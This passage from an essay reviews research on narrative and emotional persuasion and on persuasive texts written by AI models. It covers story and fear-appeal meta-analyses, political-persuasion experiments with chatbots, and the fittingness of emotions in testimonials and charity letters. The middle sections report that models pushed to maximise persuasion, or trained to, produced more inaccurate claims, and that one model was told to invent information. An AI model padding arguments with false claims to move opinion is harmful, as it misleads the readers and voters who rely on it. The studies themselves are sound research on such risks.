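The largest recent meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), pooled 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people. In 63 of them, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. Compared with these controls, people who saw or heard a story shifted towards its message by 0.276 standard deviations in attitudes, 0.316 in beliefs and 0.21 in behaviour. The shift in attitudes would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 61st percentile. The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories but only 0.112 in field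 experiments, and the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Programmes made to entertain had about the same effect as those made to educate.

None of this shows that the story form itself persuaded people, since a leaflet might have worked as well. In the other 14 comparisons, the control group got the same information without a story. Stories did better by 0.231 on average, but the margin of error was so wide (−0.133 to 0.595) that Rahmani and colleagues could not conclude that stories had any advantage. They suggest that the main strength of stories may be attracting an audience. Participants in several studies enjoyed the story more than the factual version, but none of the experiments comparing the two let people choose whether to watch, so this idea remains untested.

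Oschatz and Marker did find an advantage for stories. Across 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message, stories were 0.17 standard deviations more effective at changing attitudes and 0.16 at changing intentions in immediate measurements. The difference for beliefs was a negligible 0.02. The overall advantage remained at follow-up, about two months later on average.

The two teams looked at different evidence. Rahmani and colleagues searched for studies from 2009 to 2020 and included only radio, podcasts, film and television. Their studies came from 12 countries and covered subjects from prejudice to politics. Oschatz and Marker searched up to September 2018, included printed stories, and used only studies that measured effects both immediately and later. All but two of their studies were about health. The medium might explain part of the disagreement, because in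 Oschatz and Marker's data printed stories had an immediate advantage of 0.23 and audio-visual ones only 0.08. But that gap could be due to chance, and an earlier meta-analysis of health messages found no average advantage for printed stories.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in precision. Rahmani and colleagues' estimate of stories' advantage is larger than Oschatz and Marker's overall figure of 0.14, but far less certain. Both results are compatible with a small advantage. The finding on beliefs is more relevant to manipulation. People do take beliefs from stories, but neither team found that they take more from a story than from a plain message with the same content. If stories were unusually good at getting claims past people's judgement, we would expect a difference.

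An average can also hide a lot of variation. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to use a story, and calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. For stories compared with other health messages, the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.24 as a correlation, a measure of association from −1 to 1. So even if stories work better on average, the next one could easily do worse than a list of facts.

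There is even less evidence that absorption explains stories' advantage in persuasion. Oschatz and Marker could test this in only seven studies. Stories absorbed people more than other messages did, but this accounted for about 0.01 of stories' immediate advantage, and the researchers detected no contribution at follow-up.

In a 2020 meta-analysis of resistance to persuasion, Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun found that stories produced less counterarguing than other messages (a correlation of −0.13) and that more transported people showed less resistance (−0.15). Both results favour the extended model, but a correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in resistance between people. Other meta-analyses found a correlation of about 0.32 between transportation and agreement with a story. Any comparison is rough because these figures come from different sets of studies, but even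 if all the lowered resistance turned directly into agreement, it would explain less than half of that link.

### One message, three audiences

In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) tested the mechanism by giving the same two messages to three groups of Americans. Both messages argued for public investment in childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable care, and the other had no characters or plot.

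| Group | People analysed | Absorption, story compared with plain message | Counterarguing, story compared with plain message |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sample of adults | 1,747 | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| State legislators | 297 | No difference | Higher |
| Users of the survey site Prolific | 500 | Higher | No difference |

The extended model predicts that a story will increase absorption and reduce counterarguing, but no group showed both effects. In the national sample, the story increased support for the policies among people who had opposed them, even though readers were less absorbed and raised more objections. Among the legislators it backfired, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed the policies. Only the Prolific users became more absorbed, and researchers in this field often rely on volunteers like them.

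The research used a single pair of messages, and the Prolific study took place in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. The results show that a story can persuade people who are arguing with it, but this doesn't refute the theory.

It is also unclear what the counterarguing scale measures. After participants read the message, Xu and colleagues asked how much they had argued with it. The answers correlated with support for the policies at −0.66 in the national sample, −0.72 among Prolific users and −0.88 among legislators. For legislators, asking whether they argued with the message is almost the same as asking whether they oppose the policy, so a low score may mean only that they agree with it.

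Existing opinions can also affect absorption. *The role of prior attitudes in narrative persuasion* (2021) describes parallel experiments with 157 students in Germany and 399 adults in the United States. Participants read an article for or against legalising marijuana, presented either as plain arguments or through the story of a man whose best friend had died after using the drug. The story had no general advantage over the arguments. But people's earlier views on legalisation influenced how far they were transported and how much they identified with the man, which in turn affected their later attitudes. Green and Brock had found no such influence with the mall murder story, perhaps because few students have firm opinions about mall security. When a subject is already controversial, readers may become absorbed partly because they agree with the story.

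### Thinking about the real world while absorbed

Green and Brock originally proposed that transported readers lose access to some of what they know about the real world. Green and Appel have since complicated this view, saying that absorption rises and falls during a story while readers bring in their own experience. They cite a 2023 study in which Tchernev and colleagues had people continuously report their attention and their sense of being in the story, instead of reporting once at the end. The people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world.

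If absorbed readers keep thinking about their own lives, they have something to check the story against, which counts against the idea that absorption is a trance. Green and Appel add that a personal experience that contradicts a story may interrupt absorption and make the reader more critical. For example, a nurse who has worked on a measles ward would probably soon stop believing a badly researched story set on one.

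People can think about the real world while reading a story without testing the story against it. Some researchers have found that stories call up memories that support their message, and that these memories help explain why absorbed people come to agree. Someone reading about a vaccine injury may remember the cousin who had a fever after a jab but not the forty relatives who had no reaction. She is using real knowledge, but the story has influenced which part of it she uses.

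The usual questionnaire can't distinguish these cases. As *Characters matter* points out, it asks people only once, looking back on the whole experience. It also may not measure the same thing in every medium. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* gave 125 people the same narrative as either text or video, and their answers formed different patterns in the two formats.

### Do fewer objections mean that reason was bypassed?

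People who argue that stories bypass reason usually claim that absorbed readers raise fewer objections, and conclude that those readers didn't reason about what they read. The evidence that absorption reduces objections is modest and inconsistent. Even if it were strong, the conclusion would be doubtful, because readers can stop objecting for other reasons.

A story may persuade an absorbed reader because she is busy with the plot, or doesn't realise that anyone wants to persuade her, and so doesn't question a claim she normally would. Of the possible explanations, this comes closest to bypassing reason.

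A reader may also raise fewer objections because she has become less defensive. A mother who strongly opposes vaccines may start composing a rebuttal before she has finished the first sentence of a leaflet. That counts as counterarguing, but it is poor reasoning, since no evidence in the leaflet could have affected it. If a story gets her to listen long enough to consider why another mother decided differently, she raises fewer objections and reasons better.

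Or she may simply agree. A paediatrician reading the same story has no objections because she settled the question years ago, on good evidence.

Green and Brock measured how much their students enjoyed thinking hard. Those who enjoyed it were affected by the murder story about as much as the others and circled about as many false notes, which counts against the view that stories work mainly on people who don't think. Readers can also be absorbed in a text that isn't true. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), absorption predicted how much people liked, shared and commented on articles from misinformation websites. They might have shared the articles without believing them, so this doesn't show that their judgement had failed.

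An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying the quality of the reasons in a story. The vaccination story could have two versions with the same plot, length and ending. In one, the mother changes her mind because a doctor explains the risks of measles and of the vaccine. In the other, she changes it because an actor she admires is in favour. Researchers would record readers' opinions some weeks beforehand, as Green and Brock did in their smaller study. They would also need to change absorption without changing the text or giving readers a distracting task. *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion* tried to do this by showing people favourable or unfavourable reviews before they read. After finishing the story, readers could mark false notes and, as Green and Brock proposed, passages that seemed especially convincing.

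| Why absorbed readers object less | Effect of the doctor's reasons and the actor's | Who objects less | False notes marked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their guard is down | The actor persuades almost as well as the doctor | Readers of all opinions | Readers find faults that they missed the first time |
| They are less defensive | The doctor persuades clearly better | Mostly readers who opposed vaccines | Readers still criticise the actor version more |
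| They already agreed | Neither changes opinions much | Readers who favoured vaccines, whichever reviews they saw | Few, except from readers who disagreed beforehand |

The first column of results matters most. In the elaboration likelihood model, the usual sign that people are thinking about a message is that good arguments persuade them more than bad ones. If that gap shrank as readers became more absorbed, that would be evidence that absorption weakens reasoning. If the gap stayed the same, counting objections would have been misleading. None of the experiments described here varied both absorption and the quality of the reasons. Such a study would need many participants because it would have to detect a difference between differences. It might well find that each explanation is right about some readers.

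Until someone runs that test, a writer has no good grounds for treating an absorbing story as manipulative in itself. The writer also can't count on absorbed readers to catch a bad reason, given how few false notes Green and Brock's students circled. But the writer does control which reason the story gives. A reader who accepts the doctor's explanation without questioning it still has a good reason to vaccinate, while one who follows the actor makes the right choice only by luck.

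## Estimating how far AI-written texts move people

Green and Brock gave readers stories by human writers. A story by an AI assistant might affect readers differently, either because the text is different or because they know an AI wrote it.

### Stories by ChatGPT and by people

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, tested both possibilities in three experiments. They took stories from earlier studies and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions from the descriptions and materials in those studies. They also varied the label, so that some people read a human story believing ChatGPT had written it, and others read a ChatGPT story believing a human had.

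The effect of the text itself varied across the three experiments. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, ChatGPT's stories were about as absorbing as the human ones in two experiments, and readers argued with them less. In the third, ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing, and readers argued with them about as much as with the human ones. The University of Florida's press release, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, quotes Chu's view that AI is "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are", but absorption differed in only one of the three experiments.

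In two experiments, readers objected less to ChatGPT's stories but were no more absorbed in them, which fits poorly with the idea that absorption is why readers object less. Chu and Liu suggest that the stories seemed true to life because the prose was fluent and logically coherent. If so, readers may have objected less because they noticed fewer faults. We can't tell from the number of objections whether the stories had fewer faults or smooth writing hid them.

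The label had a more consistent effect. When readers believed that AI had written a story, they were less absorbed, argued with it more and agreed less with the beliefs it supported. Anyone who wants to persuade readers therefore has a motive to hide AI's role in the writing.

In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) studied stories meant only to entertain. They gave 100 German students a topic each, such as a creative saleswoman, and 50 minutes to write up to 400 words. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote a story on each of the same topics. Another 380 people each read and rated one story before anyone mentioned AI to them.

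Average absorption was 4.90 out of 7 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of a student's story would be more absorbed than a randomly chosen reader of a ChatGPT story about 56% of the time. Readers enjoyed the two sets equally and found them equally original and thought-provoking. They generally couldn't tell which stories were ChatGPT's, though frequent chatbot users did somewhat better.

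Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The students used words like "I" and "my" about thirteen times as often as ChatGPT did. Pronouns statistically accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption. Appel and colleagues think this is because such words help readers take a character's point of view. But they did not vary the pronouns independently of the rest of the story, so a high count might only be a sign of something else that absorbs readers, such as a distinctive narrator.

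If pronouns are the cause, the weakness is easy to fix, because someone who asks for a testimonial in a nurse's voice will get plenty of "I" and "my" without requesting them.

Neither set of experiments is a good guide to what current models can do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the human-written texts came from students writing for course credit and from materials written for research. Results also vary among studies of that period. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

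### Short messages and opinion pieces

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran some of the largest experiments on AI-written advocacy for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three studies included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a language model trying to persuade them, while some read a 200-word message written by one. Compared with a control group, the message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did.

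Conversations with the same models moved people about three points further. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first study again after a month, most of that advantage had gone. The message's effect had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0, and the conversation's from 8.8 to 3.2. This suggests that a one-page letter or testimonial can have about as much lasting effect as a chat, though the one-month estimates are imprecise.

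*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants, and found no overall advantage for either side. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Two of the comparisons are from Chu and Liu's experiments, and another two are from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* by Bai and colleagues (2025), who used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to write short political messages.

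The studies' results varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues had too few studies to establish why. In several of them, including the one by Bai and colleagues, they noticed that the human messages tended to be more vivid and personal, while the AI messages contained more analysis and information. If vividness gave a message a large advantage, the human messages should have been more persuasive.

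Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied a situation closer to that of the nurse who wants help with her testimonial. Adults in the United Kingdom wrote a paragraph giving their view on a political question. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph for them, based on a bare rating, a few notes or the paragraph they had already written. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

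Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted, rated those paragraphs 23 points out of 100 more informative than the unassisted ones. They also found them clearer and thought their writers sounded more hopeful and less angry. When another 7,996 people read a selection of the paragraphs, the AI-assisted ones moved their opinions 1.41 points further than the unassisted ones. This result may be consistent with the meta-analysis. If opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, 1.41 points is 0.06 standard deviations, which is within the meta-analysis's margin of error.

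The advantage was larger, at 2.87 points, where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, and was not detectable where the AI had changed that impression little. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasive gain comes from the distortion. That may be right, but they also found that the AI changed impressions most when a person's own paragraph was weak, so some of the gain may come from comparing competent prose with poor prose.

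The distortion is a problem for a testimonial in any case. Assisted writers came across as more confident, and also more extreme, which most of them said they did not want. A nurse who signs such a draft could describe her work truthfully but sound surer about the ballot measure than she is. Because so few writers edited anything, her approval of the draft is weaker protection against this than it seems.

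### Eight ways to argue

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested which style of argument works best by giving the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random, for each conversation. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and conversations under this basic prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points. The table compares the other instructions with the basic prompt. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims in the third study.

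| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: give many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega: choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic: be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
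| Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Conversations under the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points. Those under the storytelling prompt moved it by about 8.3 points, the same as the basic prompt, which gave the model no special instruction. Storytelling did slightly better than the basic prompt in some sets of conversations and slightly worse in others, but all of these differences could be due to chance.

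Of the eight instructions, those that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. One exception was the norms prompt, which produced nearly as many claims as the debate prompt but gained no persuasiveness from them, so the kind of claim probably matters as well as the number.

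The experiment also put storytelling at a disadvantage, because the instruction asked for personal experiences and a chatbot has none. The consent form had told participants that they might be talking to an AI, and a touching personal story is less convincing from a speaker who can't have lived it. The researchers compared the strategies only in conversations about politics, so storytelling could work differently in other settings, such as a charity letter that follows one child.

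### Stories on a debating forum

Human debate offers some evidence in favour of stories. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. People who change their minds reply with a delta symbol (Δ) to the comment that persuaded them. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) analysed 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

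They had seven students judge whether 620 posts and comments contained a story, then trained a language model on those judgements to score the rest. Comments rated one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for comment length and differences between users. Only about 1% of comments earned a delta, so this would mean a rise to about 1.6%.

Among the features scored separately, clear characters and a sequence of events, which make a text a narrative, raised the odds of a delta by only 3% and 6%. Curiosity, which the researchers defined as leaving readers intrigued by missing details about past events, raised them by 82%. These features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Antoniak and colleagues, and Nabhani and colleagues in an earlier study, had found weaker links between stories and persuasion on the same forum.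 The size of the link seems to depend a good deal on how researchers measure a story.

Still, stories were associated with success on this forum but gave no advantage in the experiment. A discussion that Nabhani and colleagues reproduce helps explain how both can be true. The poster argued that "be yourself" is useless advice. Another user received a delta for replying that on dates he used to act like the person he thought the woman wanted, until his parents, his friends and finally a date persuaded him to stop.

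He told that story because it had happened to him, and it was good evidence because it described someone the advice had helped. A user without that experience would have written something else. Comparing comments with and without stories therefore partly compares people who know the subject firsthand with people who don't. Adjusting for differences between users doesn't remove the problem, because the same person may know a lot about dating and nothing about farm subsidies.

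Hackenburg and colleagues removed this kind of selection by assigning the strategies at random, so the chatbot had to tell stories whether or not they suited the issue. But the dating story may have worked because someone had lived through it and chose to mention it for its relevance, and random assignment removed those conditions too.

The two studies also used different baselines and measures of persuasion. The forum study compared stories with ordinary, perhaps careless, comments, whereas the experiment compared them with text a capable model had written to be as persuasive as possible. A delta shows that one person who had asked for objections publicly accepted one, while the experiment averaged small shifts across thousands of people who had not asked to have their minds changed.

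The randomised result is the better evidence for someone deciding whether to tell an assistant to put a story into a political argument, and it gives no reason to expect the story to make the argument more persuasive. The forum study is more informative about the effect of people describing their own relevant experience. That would favour helping a real nurse tell her own story over inventing a nurse, apart from the ethics. Neither study tested a one-page appeal with and without its story, the comparison a fundraiser would most like to see.

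### Why more facts meant less accuracy

The information prompt looks like the most respectable of the eight because it asks the model to give people evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that evidence by using GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

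The share of accurate claims was lower when the most persuasive models were told to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts combined. The model also made more claims under the information prompt, about 28 per conversation rather than about 9. Together, these figures imply that a typical conversation contained roughly ten or eleven inaccurate claims under the information prompt, up from about two under the others.

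David Rand, one of the researchers, explained to a journalist that someone who needs a million facts is "going to run out of good ones" and will fill the quota with worse ones, a remark that Smithsonian Magazine (2025) repeated. There may be only five or six solid findings that support a given policy, so a model told to supply many facts will use those and then add weaker ones.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the normal information prompt. That is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also added no persuasive effect across all the conditions once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that participants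 responded to the amount of apparent evidence and had little chance to check it in a chat of about nine minutes.

Training for persuasion could have the same side effect. In one method, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best, and the chatbot sent that one. This made smaller open models more persuasive by 2.3 points. It also led them to make more claims, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false statements, but the method favored replies that moved opinion, and replies with more claims moved it more.

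Large losses of accuracy were avoidable. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, with the information prompt, the average accuracy score of xAI's Grok-3 fell from 69 to 46, while that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell only from 83 to 78. Fine-tuning the open models on earlier successful conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. But users and developers who want as much persuasion as possible have an incentive to make any model pad its arguments.

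### A factual style can mislead

Suppose the campaign asks an assistant for two versions of the nurse's testimonial. In the first, she describes the night she had to look after eleven patients and what it was like to tell a family that she had come too late. The second is calm and gives staffing ratios, a percentage fall in deaths and the results of three hospital studies. If the night happened and the studies do not exist, only the second version misleads voters, though many people would check only the first for manipulation.

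The second version would not bypass voters' reason, because it gives them figures to weigh. A careful voter who weighs them properly will still reach an unsupported conclusion, and she may be worse off than a careless one because she takes the figures seriously. Klenk's account fits this case better. On that account, a model that adds figures because they persuade, whether or not they are true, is indifferent to reasons even when its output consists entirely of reasons.

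This doesn't show that emotional texts are safer, because the accuracy scores cover only claims that someone could check. A moving anecdote, such as a chatbot's story about a neighbour's long wait for surgery, can be entirely false without containing any such claims. The scores may therefore make storytelling look more truthful than it was. The study also compared the information prompt with all the other prompts combined, rather than factual writing with emotional writing.

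The evidence counts against using tone as a filter. An assistant that toned down every tearful passage and approved every statistic would have let through most of the false claims Hackenburg and colleagues found. It would also have weakened the honest version of the nurse's testimonial, in which the feeling came from something that happened to her.

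## Checking that the feelings and claims are warranted

An assistant has to compare both the feelings and the claims in a draft with the facts, because a passage's emotional tone doesn't show whether it is honest or accurate. Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when its kind and strength suit the facts it responds to.

### Fitting emotions

Fear fits danger, guilt fits one's own wrongdoing, and sadness fits a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion gives the example of someone who is afraid of a shark swimming beside her. Her fear fits if the shark is real, but not if it is a lifelike replica that marine biologists are steering by remote control, because then she is in no danger. Even then, her fear is warranted, because everything she can see suggests that she is in danger.

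Readers often respond sensibly to an appeal but feel something that doesn't fit the facts. Donors who trust a charity, for example, have good reason to feel alarmed when they read that a child needs money by Friday, even if there is no deadline. A writer therefore can't defend a passage by pointing out that readers responded sensibly to it.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, whose 2000 paper shaped the debate about fittingness, noted that an emotion can be wrong in kind or in strength. Terror at a mild side effect is too strong, though some worry would fit. For a donor who did nothing to cause a distant drought, guilt is probably the wrong kind of feeling, but sympathy would fit. Some philosophers would say guilt fits too, because they think comfortable people do wrong by giving so little. Their view is compatible with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. The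 entry describes guilt trips as tricking people into inappropriate or excessive guilt, but says that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral choice may not be manipulative.

An emotion can also be useful without being fitting. The entry on emotion gives the example of a customer who has lost his receipt and shouts at a clerk until the clerk gives in. His anger is useful to him, but it isn't fitting, because the clerk has done nothing to deserve it. Similarly, a fundraiser may find that making donors feel guilty doubles donations, but that doesn't show whether the donors have done anything wrong.

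Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, explains how a fitting emotion can contribute to a good argument. His main example is Sojourner Truth, a formerly enslaved campaigner who told a women's convention in Ohio in 1851 that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped as much as any man could. On Dow's reconstruction, these facts lead listeners to admire women's contributions, then to feel indignant that people who contribute so much get so much less than men, and from that indignation to conclude that they should not oppose votes for women. The feelings are steps between the evidence and the conclusion, so they can support the conclusion only as well as the evidence supports them. Dow also borrows the philosopher Michael Brady's point that if a bull is charging at me, its horns and speed are evidence of danger, but my fear is not further evidence. A writer can test a draft by asking whether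 its facts would still support the conclusion if the reader felt nothing.

Some people would prefer less emotion in politics. The University of Birmingham's *Being motivated by emotion is not helping us make good political decisions* warns that voters swayed by emotional appeals may be helping authoritarianism, with anger a particular concern. Dow, however, worries that demanding dispassionate speech gives even more weight to white, middle-class men and less to groups who speak more emotively. Checking whether an emotion is warranted partly addresses both concerns, since it would allow Truth's indignation but reject anger about an invented offence.

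### What a well-informed reader would feel

A draft passes this check if a well-informed reader would still think the feeling it evokes suits the facts. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) similarly argues that an emotion is fitting if it would still be warranted under ideal information. He imagines an investor whose broker calls to say the stock market has crashed, just before the investor's phone dies. The investor's fear is warranted, because on the available evidence the money may be gone. But the money is already either lost or safe, so someone who knew all the facts would feel sadness or relief instead.

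If ideal information included the whole future, Blatter notes, no fear would ever be fitting, because the reader would know how everything turned out. He suggests that a more moderate standard would do. For a letter or testimonial, a reasonable standard is everything relevant that the user knows, plus whatever the user or the assistant could easily find out.

Suppose the nurse's testimonial describes the night she had eleven patients, and readers become angry about the hospital's staffing. If the hospital regularly runs wards that way, readers who knew this would probably stay angry. If a snowstorm had kept half the staff at home that night, readers who knew this would still sympathise with the nurse and her patients, but would no longer blame the staffing policy. Every detail of the description could be accurate in both cases. To notice the problem, the assistant has to work out what the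 passage makes readers feel and towards whom, then ask the user about the facts this feeling depends on.

Even well-informed people disagree about which feelings fit. A story about a landlord evicting a family will make one reader angry at the landlord, while another will think he was entitled to his property. Blatter's distinction between descriptive and evaluative fit helps with such disagreements. An emotion can fail descriptively because the person is wrong about the facts, or evaluatively because the person cares about something that doesn't merit it. His example of the second failure is someone who fears losing arbitrary power over other people. That person may really be about to lose the power, but no one should value it.

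An assistant can be strict about whether an emotional appeal fits the facts, such as whether the family was behind on the rent and whether such evictions are common. It has less authority on contested values, and can reasonably help a tenants' group express anger that a landlords' association would think misplaced. In such cases, it can ask whether well-informed people who share the writer's values would find the feeling fitting. Some ugly appeals could pass this weaker test. Many of them also rest on false claims, for example about how much crime a minority commits, and can be rejected on the facts. The rest may be wrong for moral reasons that have little to do with whether the feeling is fitting.

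The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work includes *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018), proposes that in ideal democratic persuasion, people appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they themselves share. This condition does not require anyone to settle which emotions fit. A consultant who privately thinks a crime wave is trivial, but writes an advertisement to terrify pensioners about it, clearly violates the condition.

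Requiring persuaders to feel the emotion they evoke seems too strict in some cases. A doctor can truthfully frighten a smoker without being frightened herself, since her own lungs aren't in danger. She need only believe that fear fits someone in the smoker's position. In other cases the condition is too lenient, because a fanatic who sincerely shares the panic he spreads would meet it even if the panic were unwarranted. The persuader's sincerity is worth knowing about, but the facts still need checking.

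An assistant can't easily check whether it shares the emotion a text is meant to evoke, because it is unclear whether a language model has emotions. It can ask the user instead, as a speechwriter might. A fundraiser who knows the child's circumstances can say whether she would feel this alarmed if she received the letter. If she wouldn't, she is asking donors to feel something she thinks the facts don't support.

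### One child or millions

Charity appeals often follow one child because fundraisers believe that people give more to a person they can picture than to many strangers. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. The best-known experiments on it are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%* describes how participants earned $5 for filling in a survey about technology and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans.

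In the first experiment, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures. Other participants first learned about research showing that people favour identified victims. They gave less to Rokia ($1.36) and about the same in response to the figures ($1.26). In another experiment, people gave $2.38 after reading Rokia's story alone and $1.43 when the figures accompanied it. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically reduces sympathy for one person without creating any for large numbers of people.

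Later evidence has been much less favourable. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between presenting an identified victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with hypothetical donations. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they found no support for the effect. They estimated that the type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

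In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying a victim raised contributions when there was one victim but not when there was a group. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested this finding with 2,003 American participants in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, participants were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

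Promising to donate costs nothing, so these replications don't prove that a real letter would raise as much money without a child in it. But fundraisers can't count on the large gap found in the 2007 experiments, and they have less reason to fear that adding the figures will ruin the appeal.

If the effect exists, it isn't clear which response is mistaken. Rokia's story may make people feel too much, or their sympathy for her may be about right and their response to the figures too weak. The experiments can't settle this because they measure how much people gave, not how much they had reason to give. Participants who knew about the research gave less to Rokia, which made them more consistent, but there is little sign that they judged a hungry child's needs any better.

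The answer probably depends on the choice the donor faces. Someone deciding whether to care about a famine at all may know the death toll and feel almost nothing. One child's story can correct that numbness, just as the anti-smoking film reminded smokers of a danger they already knew about. But a story might persuade someone dividing a fixed sum between charities to pay for one child's expensive operation when the same money would treat fifty others. Her sympathy may be fitting, but she has neglected the fifty. A letter can tell the child's story to make the problem real, and give the number of children affected so that donors can see its size.

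### Fear appeals

The evidence on fear is stronger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 participants. Messages designed to frighten people moved their attitudes, intentions and behaviour an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with less frightening messages or no message. Entertainment stories have about the same size of effect on attitudes. The researchers identified no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

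None of this shows that the fear was warranted, because a false alarm might have worked as well. Fear appeals were more effective when they depicted the danger as severe and the audience as likely to suffer it. A writer who wants results therefore has a motive to exaggerate both, and training a model on results can reward the same exaggeration. Fear appeals also worked better when they included efficacy statements, which tell people that they can take the recommended action and that it will help. For example, telling a smoker where to get help with quitting gives her a way to act on her fear, which benefits her as well as the campaign. If a draft frightens readers and offers them only a donation or a vote as a response, the assistant should check that it would reduce the danger.

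### What readers learn from fiction

Fiction needs a different check, because its author doesn't present the events as true. Tolstoy did not lie about Anna Karenina, and readers who pity her haven't made a mistake. But Dow argues that a feeling can help justify a belief only if the person is committed to the truth of the thoughts behind the feeling. Pity for a character the reader knows is invented doesn't meet this condition. By the same reasoning, a reader who fears for the sick boy in the vaccination story has not gained evidence that measles is dangerous, even though it is.

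Novels also contain statements about the real world, such as where a street is or how a disease spreads, and readers often learn from them. In 1997 Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students at Yale and Princeton stories whose characters made false claims, for instance that mental illness is contagious. Students became more likely to accept the claims if the story was set at the other university, but not if it was set at their own. The researchers suggested that a familiar setting made students read more critically. When Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock repeated the work in 1999, the stories again changed beliefs, but the setting made no reliable difference.

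Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, had people read stories that contained general knowledge, some of it wrong. A story might correctly say that sailors use a sextant to navigate by the stars, or wrongly say that they use a compass. On a later quiz, readers gave some of the stories' wrong answers. Many also thought they had known these "facts" before reading the story, so they would have had little reason to doubt them.

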